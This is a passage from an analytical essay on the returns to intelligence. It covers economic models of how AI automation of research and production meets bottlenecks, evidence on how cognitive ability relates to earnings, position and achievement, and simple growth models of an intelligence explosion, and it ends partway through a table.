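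| 75% | 1.8 | 8.1 | 36 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | no limit |

Neither kind of improvement raises output much alone. Infinite productivity without wider range gives 2.25, and so does full automation by machines no better than today's (the two figures match only because of the starting values). Together, the two improvements can raise output without limit, so in economic terms range and productivity are complements.

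Range matters so much because once the machines are fast, the tasks left to people take nearly all the time. Giving the machines another task reduces that time, whereas making them faster shortens only the small remainder. The effect also grows as machines take over more tasks. Halving the remaining human tasks halves the delay they cause and doubles the money available for each one, so the ceiling quadruples, for example from 9 to 36.

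This makes the frontier sense part of the output sense again. In Jones's model, unlike in the threshold model, the value of being able to do one more task depends on how many other tasks still slow the work. The first task that AI takes over may add little, and the last few may add more than all the earlier ones combined. The dead engineer's notebook was a small example of this.

It also limits what one can conclude from the figure of 2.25. Jones's "return to machine intelligence" is the gain from doing a fixed set of tasks better, but a more intelligent machine will usually be able to do more tasks as well. The ceiling of 2.25 therefore applies to a machine that becomes infinitely good at its present tasks and never learns new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI research, using "efficiency" to mean output per unit of computing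 power on automated tasks and "capability" to mean the share of tasks that AI can do.

The 225 needs just as much care, because it assumes that all machines, including telescopes and centrifuges, become infinitely productive along with AI. Jones notes that such multiples are further out of reach if AI does only some of the machine tasks. His model implies a ceiling of about 18 if AI does half of the machine tasks and 90% of the human ones, because the remaining instruments and buildings haven't improved. The ceiling would be 36 even if AI took over every human task.

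Jones asks what it would take to make progress ten times as fast, the speedup Amodei guesses for biology. With θ = −1, this is possible only if machines take over at least about half of the human research tasks, however capable the machines are. If they take over 60%, they have to become roughly a hundred times as productive, and at 80%, roughly ten times. Amodei expects AI to perform, direct or improve nearly everything biologists do, partly by controlling laboratory robots and partly by telling people which experiments to run. AI takes over lab work when it controls the robots, but people still do that work when AI only tells them which experiments to run. Amodei and Jones may therefore disagree less about how strong the bottlenecks are than about how much of biology AI will take over.

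Jones expects AI to have the largest effects in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics and software design, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of it. The effects also depend on reliability. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones points out that an exam score averages a candidate's answers, so 98% is an excellent mark, but a rocket with 2% of its parts faulty may not fly. An AI that does a task well most of the time might therefore still need a person to check its work, and the checking then slows the rest of the work.

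### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Small changes in θ make a large difference to the ceiling. If machines account for a third of spending and their range doesn't change, infinite productivity speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5 when θ is extremely low, 2.25 when θ is −1, 3.4 when it is −½, and 11 when it is −0.2. At θ = 0 there is no ceiling. Anyone using the model therefore has to say where θ lies and why.

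The main evidence for θ ≈ −1 comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones of teams and individuals in science and invention. They fitted a formula like the one above to hundreds of fields separately and found θ below zero in every field and around −1 in the typical one. In a footnote, Jones says the study used differences between people, not between machines. He thinks the same principles apply to machines, which may be true but is a substantial assumption. Evidence that a weak colleague can drag down a strong team does not tell us how far a laboratory could reorganise itself around a very cheap machine.

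Jones also argues from experience. Amdahl's law, a rule about the speed of computers, combines the speeds of a system's parts by a harmonic mean, which corresponds to θ = −1. Research also depends on many steps that all have to succeed. And scientists have already had machines that were almost infinitely better than people at important tasks. Jones's computer takes a minute to do the matrix calculation in one large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the understanding of economics hasn't sped up to match. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, but drug designers still have most of their work to do after they know a protein's shape. Jones admits that progress in economics is hard to measure, so the statistical example rests on an impression, though most economists would probably share it.

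His most striking comparison is between computers and the whole economy. Over five decades, the number of calculations that a dollar buys rose by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, only tripled. These figures fit a world without ceilings almost as well as a world with bottlenecks. At θ = 0, every input keeps a constant share of spending however cheap it gets, so an input with a 2% share that improves by a factor of 10¹⁷ multiplies output by 10^(0.02 × 17), or about 2.2. Information-processing equipment accounts for slightly less than 2% of US output, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models. Computers may therefore have had a modest effect because people spend little of their money on them, and not because an absolute limit was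 near. The comparison does rule out the ordinary average, under which output would have grown far more.

Better evidence would come from experiments like those Jones suggests, which change how much AI or human work goes into each task and measure the effect on the final result. For research on AI itself, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an inconclusive attempt to estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, using changes in their relative prices. Its ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of each, which is expensive. A cheap alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If bottlenecks are strong, doubling one should help much less than doubling both. Managers' guesses would be weak evidence, but they would be about the relevant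 inputs.

### When the physical world grows slowly

Faster research doesn't necessarily make the economy grow faster. Jones thinks bottlenecks are nested, in that each field averages over its tasks and the economy then averages over its fields. Computers and farming have improved enormously, but people also want restaurant meals, and a restaurant works much as it did fifty years ago. As computers and corn get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on the things that haven't improved.

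Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply this reasoning to the economy as a whole. They divide it into two sectors. The intelligence sector contains all work that somebody could do remotely, and the physical sector contains work that needs a body on the spot, including highly skilled work such as surgery. If P is physical output and I is now the output of the intelligence sector, total output is

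Y = [τ·P^θ + (1 − τ)·I^θ]^(1/θ),

where τ is the weight of the physical sector and θ plays the same part as in Jones's model. When θ is negative, I^θ shrinks towards zero as I grows, so Y approaches τ^(1/θ)·P. Further intelligence then adds almost nothing, and output grows only as fast as the physical sector does. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. A better recipe improves a meal, but somebody still has to cook it, and there is a limit to how much better a recipe can make it.

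They expect saturation to matter because the two sectors grow at very different rates. By their figures, the price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months. The stock of capital in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and the population grows by less than 1% a year. Industrial robots fell in price from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, an impressive drop for a machine, though very slow by the standards of software.

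Saturation follows from the sign of θ, which Kording and Marinescu assume. Nobody has measured how well intelligence can replace physical work, so they borrow a figure for how well capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing. This elasticity of substitution is 0.6, which corresponds to θ = −0.67, a slightly weaker bottleneck than Jones's −1. They also argue that the evidence so far fits saturation. Information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak, and studies of early chatbots across whole economies found that users saved only about 3 to 5% of their time. But early chatbots were unreliable and most firms hadn't learned to use them, so the time savings would probably have been small with or without saturation. Kording and Marinescu also point out that only 5% of firms had successfully introduced custom AI tools, but failures to get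 a tool working are weak evidence about the value of extra intelligence.

To study wages, Kording and Marinescu first hold the amounts of AI and physical capital fixed and let AI take over a growing share of the tasks in the intelligence sector. Cheap intelligence raises wages by making physical workers more productive, but displaced office workers move into physical jobs, which lowers wages. In the baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the baseline values to illustrate this pattern, so it is a weak forecast. If the physical sector's weight τ is 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise throughout.

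They then let the amount of AI grow while AI takes over the whole intelligence sector in five years. If AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and level off. If it doubles every two years, they rise more slowly but don't fall. But if intelligence is a good substitute for physical work (θ = 0.25) and AI doubles every two years, wages fall before automation is complete, then recover and can grow without limit. A society that finds ways to replace physical goods and services with virtual ones would get more output and avoid saturation, but its workers might be worse off for a while.

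### If bottlenecks can be engineered away

Kording and Marinescu write that "you cannot build a car with pure intelligence". One objection is that intelligence can design robots that build cars, and then robots that build robots. If machines can do physical work cheaply, P can grow quickly, and the ceiling on output rises with it. This objection applies Amodei's point about timescales to the whole economy.

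Kording and Marinescu reply that one could relabel the two sectors as a machine domain and a human domain, and the model would work as before, provided that some tasks remain where replacing people isn't worthwhile. That is true, but it weakens their conclusion, because saturation then lasts only as long as the boundary between the domains stays fixed, and the objector was asking whether it will. Kording and Marinescu think it unlikely that machines will replace all labour, because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more so.

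Physical work could remain a bottleneck long after machines take over cognitive work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economy in which physical tasks need far more computing power to automate than cognitive ones. In its example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Workers' share of income settles near one half between those dates, then falls to zero. The dates depend on assumed costs and aren't predictions, but they show how a bottleneck could last for decades and still be temporary. If physical work needed infinite computing power, or if the supply of computing power stopped growing, workers would keep a share of income permanently.

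Trammell and Korinek set out what growth models imply once the bottleneck is gone. At present, they say, capital and labour are complements or close to it, so more machines without more or better workers bring diminishing returns. In the extreme opposite case, machines can do everything workers do, and output is

Y = A·K + B·L,

where K is the stock of machines, L is labour, and A is roughly how many machines one machine can build in a year. Machines can now multiply without waiting for workers. Output grows exponentially even if A never improves, and if A does improve the growth rate itself keeps rising. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. Trammell and Korinek regard the combination of much faster growth and a falling labour share as a robust result, and one that holds whenever machines are good enough substitutes, even if they are not perfect ones.

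Partial automation has much milder effects. In a model where every task is necessary and machines can do only some of them, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year produces steady exponential growth, of the kind industrial economies already have. Growth explodes only when machines can do all the tasks, or when automation gets so far ahead of the supply of machines that firms use workers and machines interchangeably. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also find that bottlenecks slow growth in a model where AI can automate both production and research, because slowly improving labour holds back the rest.

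If research is automated but making things still requires people, the effect on growth depends on which estimates are used. With one standard set, Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run growth in output per person would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1% a year, growth in output per person would rise from 0.33% to 0.5%. There could be a long period of much faster growth first, and fast research might also lead sooner to machines that automate everything else. Other estimates, which matter most when AI research improves AI itself, allow explosive growth.

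The effect on wages is the least certain. If labour and machines are the only inputs, extra machines can't lower the average wage, and they may raise it rapidly if people remain even slightly different from robots. But wages can fall if equipment that people used to work with goes to robots instead, or if a third input such as land is scarce. Trammell and Korinek discuss an earlier model by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise and then fall as automation becomes complete, much like Kording and Marinescu's baseline. They consider the rise robust but say the fall depends on how the last stage of automation happens.

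An economy that had automated all its labour would still need land, energy and minerals. If one of these were fixed in supply and strongly complementary to everything else, growth would eventually stop. This would be the ceiling Kording and Marinescu describe, with land rather than physical work as the limit. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to constrain growth in the foreseeable future, since people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. In a milder case, where land earns a constant 5% of income, technical progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20% a year after full automation. The same progress produces growth of 1.5% a year today, when labour is also fixed and capital earns a third of income.

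These cases should differ in the data well before any ceiling is close. A true bottleneck's share of income rises as everything else gets cheaper. Restaurants' share of household spending, for example, rose relative to farming's. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and Trammell and Korinek find no appreciable rise in that share.

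## Returns as pay, position and achievement among people

The models of whole economies depend on values of θ that nobody has measured directly. The evidence on differences between people is much better, because armies and schools have tested hundreds of thousands of teenagers and researchers can look up what became of them. Here the gain is a more able person's higher pay, better position, or achievements such as patents.

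### Estimating a wage return

Labour economists usually estimate the return to cognitive skill by fitting an equation like this to data on many workers:

log w = α + β·T + γ·X + ε.

Here w is a worker's wage, T is the test score in standard deviations, X stands for other known facts such as age and sex, and ε is everything else that affects pay. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the wage, a β of 0.1 means that each extra standard deviation in test score goes with about 10% more pay.

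If the percentage return is constant, each extra standard deviation adds more money than the one before. At 18% per standard deviation, someone who would earn $40,000 with an average score gains $7,200 from the first extra standard deviation and about $11,800 from the fourth. But this pattern is built into the equation, so a good estimate of β doesn't show that returns keep rising at the top.

In *Returns to skills around the world* (2015), Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues used a survey that tested adults of all working ages in 23 countries. They found that mid-career workers' wages were, on average, 18% higher for each additional standard deviation of numeracy. The figure was between 12 and 15% in eight countries, including all the Nordic ones, and 28% in the United States. In *Coping with Change* (2017), the same economists extended the comparison to 32 countries and found larger returns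 in faster-growing economies, which fits their idea that skill helps people most when work is changing.

These are associations, and they can be biased as estimates of the effect of ability for several reasons, most obviously because able people often have other advantages. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* compares two American cohorts at age 29. In the later cohort, followed from 1979, a one standard deviation increase in ability was associated with 34% more income, or 29.6% more after adjusting for family background, so family background explains only a small part of the association. In the earlier cohort, the figure was only about 8% with or without the adjustment, which suggests that the return varies considerably between generations.

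Personality matters as well. According to *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024), conscientious people do better at school and earn more, while extraverts do worse at school but do well at work. Conscientious people may also try harder on tests, in which case part of β reflects conscientiousness rather than ability.

Schooling is harder to deal with. Able children stay in education longer, and education raises pay, so an economist who puts years of schooling into X removes one of the main ways in which ability pays. Falch and Sandgren (2008), in *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, used test scores from age ten and earnings from age 20 to 65 and found that most of the return came through education. Hauser (2010), in *Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course*, says that ability affects economic success almost entirely through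 education. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* lists lower estimates of the share that comes through education, from 41% to 72%. It also gives the rule of thumb, which economists use to value protecting children from lead, that one IQ point raises earnings by about 2%. Over 15 points that compounds to 35%, close to the figure for the 1979 cohort.

Some biases make the return look too small. Sleeping badly before the test makes a person's score a poor measure of ability, and such noise pulls β towards zero. Measuring pay too early also understates the lifetime return, as Hanushek and colleagues found. Stewart-Williams, in *Why Two People with the Same IQ Can End Up Living Very Different Lives*, summarises research in which IQ matters more for income as people get older, while the effect of specific abilities, such as being better with numbers than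 words, stays fairly steady. Testing adults, as Hanushek and colleagues did, risks overstating the return, because a job that involves numbers all day may keep a person numerate. Tests taken in childhood or at conscription avoid this problem.

### The Swedish plateau

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the test scores of about 59,000 Swedish conscripts, taken at age 18 or 19, with eleven years of their wages centred on age 40. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them, though they earned twice as much as the next 2%, according to Linköping University (2023). The plateau was weaker for occupational prestige.

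Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute extreme success largely to family resources and luck. A model by Denrell and Liu, explained in Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, shows how luck could produce the pattern. Each simulated person has some level of skill and makes repeated attempts, and each success makes the next more likely. Very skilled people do well, but they are rare and would succeed anyway. Moderately skilled people are so common that the few who have early luck fill most of the places at the top. If early luck has a strong enough effect, the most successful people are on average less skilled than the moderately successful.

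A return is the average wage of people at each level of ability, but this result gives the average ability of people at each wage, so it is easy to misread. Suppose a country has 100 exceptionally able people and 1,500 fairly able ones. Among the exceptional people, 10% get a top job and 20% get a job one tier down. Among the fairly able, 2% get a top job and 4% get one a tier down. The top tier then has 10 exceptional people and 30 fairly able ones, and the tier below has 20 and 60. Average ability is the same in both tiers, a perfect plateau, even though an exceptional person is five times as likely as a fairly able one to reach either tier.

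The plateau was also absent in Finland. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) did the same analysis with Finnish conscripts, using 336,000 men in the strictest version. The Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar up to the top tenth of earners, where the Finnish curve gets steeper. In the top 1% of earners, 29% of the men had the highest of nine possible grades on the test. When Terviö instead plotted average earnings against ability, earnings rose at every level of ability, and again faster near the top.

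Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2025), in *Steeper at the Top*, added Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country, and found nearly the same pattern there. The top percentile of earners scored about one standard deviation above the median earner, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom percentile. Very low scores were almost absent at the top. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) connects this with a claim in the book *Talent*, by Tyler Cowen and Daniel Gross, that the very best performers in almost any field are extremely smart. That claim goes too far, because the average Finn in the top 1% of earners was at about the 80th percentile of the test, which is good but hardly extreme. Top earners' scores are fairly similar across the three countries, but the results differ on whether scores are still rising with earnings at the top.

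Nobody has explained the disagreement. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023) points out that Sweden's top 1% is only about 590 men, but their average has a standard error of roughly 0.04 standard deviations, far too small to hide a rise like Finland's. Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income* suggests that the Swedes were at an earlier stage of their careers, but this can't explain the main result, because both studies measured earnings between ages 35 and 45. Terviö considers whether rich Swedes take more of their income as capital gains, or whether future top earners in Sweden didn't bother with the test, and finds neither very convincing. The rising curve is probably the better description of the Nordic countries as a group, because it appears in two countries against one and in much larger samples.

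### Does more ability ever stop helping?

Brown, Wai and Chabris, in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, found no harm from high ability and no threshold above which ability stops mattering, though a popular idea places one at an IQ of 100 or 120. They used data on 48,558 people from four representative cohorts in the United States and Britain, and compared how well a straight line and a curve fit the relationship between ability and outcomes in work, education, health and social life. The straight lines had an average R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a formula accounts for, between 0.002 and 0.256, depending on the type of outcome. Allowing a curve added 0.001 to R² on average.

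This is strong evidence against a threshold at 120 but weak evidence about the top 1%, who are too few to affect R² much. Suppose an outcome rises by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of ability, which is near the top of their range. If the benefit stopped completely at an IQ of 120, a straight line would lose about 0.006 of R². If it stopped at the top 1%, the line would lose about 0.0005, which would be easy to miss.

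The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth was designed for this range. Since the early 1970s it has followed people who did exceptionally well by age 13 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam for 17-year-olds. Ordinary school tests can't tell these children apart because they all get nearly everything right. Lubinski and Benbow, who run the study, write in *Intellectual Precocity* (2021) that the top 1% covers over a third of the range of ability. They divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by SAT score and compared their outcomes more than 25 years later. The top quarter was considerably more likely than the bottom quarter to have doctorates, patents, scientific or literary publications, and incomes in the top 5%. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population.

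*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* groups 1,586 participants by highest degree to test whether better universities might explain these differences. In each group (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), participants with higher scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

Lubinski and Benbow also report on two groups in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, one from their own study and one from a programme at Duke University. In the first group, 44% earned doctorates and 15% had patents. In the Duke group, the figures were 37% and 9%. In the population, they are less than 2% and about 1%. The gap in tenure is smaller. At research-intensive universities, 7.5% of the first group and 4.3% of the Duke group had tenure, compared with 4.1% of the ordinary top 1% in Lubinski, Benbow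 and Kell's *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2014). The ordinary top 1% had about ten more years to get tenure, which somewhat favours them in the comparison.

These children had advantages besides a high score. Somebody had noticed them, since they entered talent searches, and many then took accelerated courses, which Lubinski and Benbow themselves say improved their chances. A 13-year-old with a very high SAT score is also likely to have had unusual teaching at home. The advantage of the top quarter over the bottom quarter is more convincing than any comparison with the public, because both quarters came through the same searches, but it is still an association.

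The kind of ability matters too. Of 563 participants who also took tests of spatial ability, 160 had published or patented something by age 48. Among those 160, SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the field in which they published or patented, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.5%. Those with patents tended to be stronger spatially than verbally, while those who published in the humanities or social sciences tended to be the reverse.

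The choice of outcome explains some of the conflict with the Swedish results. Terviö cites research finding that about 7% of Finnish conscripts with the highest score on the visuospatial test became inventors, against less than 1% of those below the median. At a wage return of 15% per standard deviation, the top of the Nordic range, a man three standard deviations ahead of another would earn only about 52% more. The share of men who become inventors therefore rises much more steeply with ability than wages do. The choice of outcome can't explain why Sweden differs from Finland, since both of those studies measured earnings.

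### Ability tests and job performance

Pay is an imperfect sign of how well somebody works, so industrial psychologists have tried to measure performance directly, mostly through supervisors' ratings. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of decades of this research, in which ability tests appeared to be one of the best ways to choose staff. They estimated the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51. If so, a worker one standard deviation above average in ability should be about half a standard deviation above average in performance.

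The correlation that researchers actually observed was about 0.28, and most of the dispute concerns the statistical corrections that nearly doubled it. One allows for unreliable ratings. If two supervisors who rate the same worker correlate at 0.6, the observed figure should be divided by √0.6, which gives 0.36. The other allows for range restriction. A firm that hires only high scorers has employees with similar scores, and ability then predicts little about them even if it would have predicted a lot among the applicants, much as height predicts little among professional basketball players. If applicants' scores spread u times as widely as employees' scores, a standard correction turns a correlation r into

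r′ = u·r/√(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

With r = 0.36 and u = 1.5, the result is about 0.50.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argue that earlier researchers took u from unsuitable sources. The spread narrows when a firm hires by the test, but most of the evidence came from testing existing employees whom the firm had chosen in other ways, and there the narrowing is usually small. Without the large correction, their estimate for general ability falls to 0.31. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, the American professional society for the field, reports that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, may now be the strongest predictor.

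*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the old estimate. It maintains that correcting for range restriction is appropriate for existing employees too, and rejects the claim that ability predicts performance much less well than psychologists had thought. Defenders of the old estimate are right that firms select on things related to ability, such as degrees, even if they never give a test. But the correction requires evidence of how much this selection narrows the range in each study, and a large value of u borrowed from other studies doesn't provide it. Unless such evidence turns up, Sackett and colleagues have the stronger argument.

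How much the disputed correlation matters for output depends on how much workers differ in performance. If one standard deviation of performance equals 40% of the average worker's output, one standard deviation of ability predicts a difference of about 20% of that output at a correlation of 0.51 and 12% at 0.31. Both differences are substantial, but in a job where everyone produces nearly the same amount, neither correlation would matter much.

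### Private and social returns

A wage shows the private return to ability, meaning what it brings to the person who has it. The social return also counts everyone else:

social return = private return + gains to others − losses to others.

In a simple competitive market, firms pay workers what they add to output, so the private and social returns are equal. They differ when people earn money by beating a rival, or when others benefit without paying. If a trader reads the news a second early and makes $1 million that a competitor would otherwise have made, the private return is $1 million and the social return is close to zero, apart from the value of prices adjusting a moment sooner. If an inventor's valve saves hospitals $100 million and the inventor collects $2 million of that, the social return is fifty times the private return.

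Finance is often suspected of having the first kind of gap. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, used Swedish ability data to study why pay in finance had risen so much. The talent of finance workers hadn't improved, either on average or at the top, and a higher return to talent couldn't account for the rise. They conclude that finance workers capture growing rents, meaning pay above what would keep them in the job. Much of the premium, then, is not a return to ability, either private or social. The result also weakens the common worry that banks have been drawing away a growing share of the cleverest people.

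International figures support the same conclusion. Hanushek and colleagues found lower wage returns where unions are stronger, employment protection is stricter and the public sector is larger. Arithmetic raises wages twice as much in the United States as in Denmark, but it is unlikely to raise productivity twice as much. Nordic pay-setting probably spreads the gains more evenly, which lowers the private return without lowering the social return.

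Position is the extreme case because the number of places is often fixed. According to *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability*, about half of the American leaders it covers attended an elite college or graduate school, ranging from 20.6% of members of the House of Representatives to 90.1% of academics who went to Davos. The paper counts everyone from these schools as being in the top 1% of ability, which would make that group about fifty times as common among leaders as in the population. This is an overestimate, because it relies on schools' average scores and elite schools also admit people for their family connections and athletic ability. Even a perfect measure of ability would show only who gets the positions. If every candidate for the House became more intelligent, it would still have 435 members, and the public would benefit only if they governed better.

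### How small leads become large rewards

A trader who is right 51% of the time is only slightly more accurate than one who tosses a coin. But over 10,000 independent bets of equal size, the first trader will on average win 200 more bets than they lose, and has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead, compared with about 50% for the coin-tosser. Investors who see the results will give the first trader more money to bet with, so a difference of one percentage point in accuracy can lead to a large difference in wealth and in how long a career lasts.

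Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in output without any contest, if the abilities multiply. The physicist William Shockley proposed in the 1950s that publishing a paper requires several abilities in succession, such as finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a result and writing it up. If output is the product of eight such factors, someone who is 10% better at each produces 1.1⁸, or about 2.1 times as much. Someone 50% better at each produces over 25 times as much. This extra output is real, whereas much of the trader's gain came from other traders' losses.

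Technology can further increase the reward for being slightly better. A slightly better surgeon still operates on one patient at a time, but slightly better software can go to every customer in the world at almost no extra cost, leaving the second-best program with very little of the market. The reward to the best program's maker therefore depends on the size of the market as well as the lead. The social gain is only how much better the winning program is than the one people would otherwise have used.

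Rewards can also make later rewards more likely. Kwiek (2018), in *High research productivity in vertically undifferentiated higher education systems*, describes science as a system in which a few scholars write most of the papers and small differences in talent lead to disproportionate success, because performance brings resources that help with later work. Luck can be amplified in the same way, as in Denrell and Liu's model. A thousandfold difference in income or citations is therefore poor evidence either that ability differed greatly or that it didn't matter.

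### Able people who work on something else

The commenter on *Returns to intelligence* who said that society already has enough smart people was objecting to the idea that more intelligence would solve its problems. If the able people we have work in share trading, additional able people will probably do the same. Another reader replied that sorting people was easier before 1971, when a judge stopped employers from using IQ tests. That overstates the ruling, in which the US Supreme Court restricted tests that excluded black applicants and had no demonstrated connection with the job. If Sackett and colleagues are right, a firm loses little by replacing ability tests with structured interviews.

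The same reader made a better point, which was that a person who wants to do important engineering has to spend years meeting employers and impressing managers, and this leaves less time for learning engineering. The reader thought AI models would avoid this trade-off, because anyone can test a model as much as they like and the model doesn't have to spend its training getting to know a future boss.

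The objection is strongest when only a little talent is added. Trading pays well partly because few people are ahead of the rest, and a large number of equally quick newcomers would compete away most of the profit. Some traders would then look for other work, perhaps on problems that matter more. But neglected problems often stay neglected because nobody will pay to solve them, and increasing the number of able people doesn't in itself change that.

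Large additions also fall outside the data. The wage returns above reflect how scarce skill is now, so they can't simply be multiplied by a million new workers. They also can't be extended to much higher ability. Even the top 1 in 10,000 is less than four standard deviations above the mean, and on the usual IQ scale only about one person alive should score above 195, so a score of 300 has no agreed meaning. People at the top of the range share most of their limits with everyone else. They need sleep, take about twenty years to educate and can work on only one thing at a time. Everyone in a sample of human wages has these limits, so a regression on those wages can't estimate what ability would be worth to something without them.

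## Returns as intelligence that produces more intelligence

The people in a sample of human wages also can't upgrade their own brains. A gifted engineer can earn more or invent more, but can't use those gains to make their own brain faster. A machine might be able to, and the oldest use of "returns" in AI forecasting is based on this possibility. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

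An intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because each machine could build a better one and the improvements could still shrink so fast that they add up to very little. If the first improvement has size 1 and each one leads to another k times as large, the total is 1 + k + k² + …, which comes to 2 when k is ½ and 10 when k is 0.9, and has no limit when k is 1 or more. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treats the explosion as a quantitative question about how much cognitive work yields when a mind uses it to make better minds.

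### Yudkowsky's three cases

The k comes from nuclear physics. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago that reached a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down.

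The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If they had all come at once, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of the reaction depends on both k and how long each round takes. A round of AI improvement might take years if it requires a new chip factory, or hours if a system can rewrite its own code.

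Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds must behave like uranium, but he uses k to separate three positions.

If k is well below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each further gain of the same size, and the easy discoveries are made first. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself might then gain only log(w), and if it reinvests that gain, the total rises only to log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000, the gain is 6.908 before reinvestment and 6.915 after it, and a further round adds less than 0.00001. In this case, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one copy would.

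When k is slightly above one, the result is "combustion". The world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and for decades it has grown roughly exponentially, without stalling or exploding. A single AI would be a tiny part of that economy, so most progress in AI would come from the rest of it. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who still expects AI to shorten the economy's doubling time to between a month and a year.

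An intelligence explosion requires k to be far above one, and Yudkowsky argues that it is. Agriculture, science and computers all brought large gains, even though nobody could use those gains to make human brains larger or faster. An AI could use its gains to improve its own brain, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

His evidence that improvement doesn't become exponentially harder comes from human evolution. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but says a longer analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

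The main weakness is that time is a poor measure of how much effort an improvement took. Once hominids had tools and language, intelligence may have become more useful to them, and natural selection would then have favoured it more strongly. Progress could therefore have stayed steady even as improvements became harder, just as a company can keep inventing at the same pace by hiring ever more researchers. Hominids also never reinvested their intelligence by designing smarter successors. At best, the hominid record shows how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, which is only part of what determines k.

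### A simple growth law

In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the difficulty of each further improvement "recalcitrance". Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* writes out the model and generalises it. If W is the work going into a system and R(I) is the work needed to add one more unit of intelligence, then

dI/dt = c·W/R(I).

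Eventually the system does nearly all the work on itself, so W can be replaced by I. If R is constant, the system improves in proportion to its intelligence. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and progress is constant. Setting R(I) = I^(1−α) covers these cases and the others:

dI/dt = c·I^α.

For any α other than 1, the solution is

I^(1−α) = I₀^(1−α) + (1 − α)·c·t,

where I₀ is the starting level. There are four regimes:

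- At α = 0, I = I₀ + ct, which is constant progress.
- For α between 0 and 1, growth is polynomial. At α = ½, for example, I eventually grows with the square of time.
- At α = 1, the law has the solution I = I₀·e^(ct), which is exponential growth.
- For α above 1, the right-hand side of the solution shrinks and reaches zero after a time I₀^(1−α)/((α − 1)·c), at which point I is infinite.

Doubling times explain the last result. Each doubling takes 2^(1−α) times as long as the one before, which is 71% as long at α = 1.5. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, for the same reason that ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1.

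The table starts each system at 1, improving at 10% a year.

| α | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
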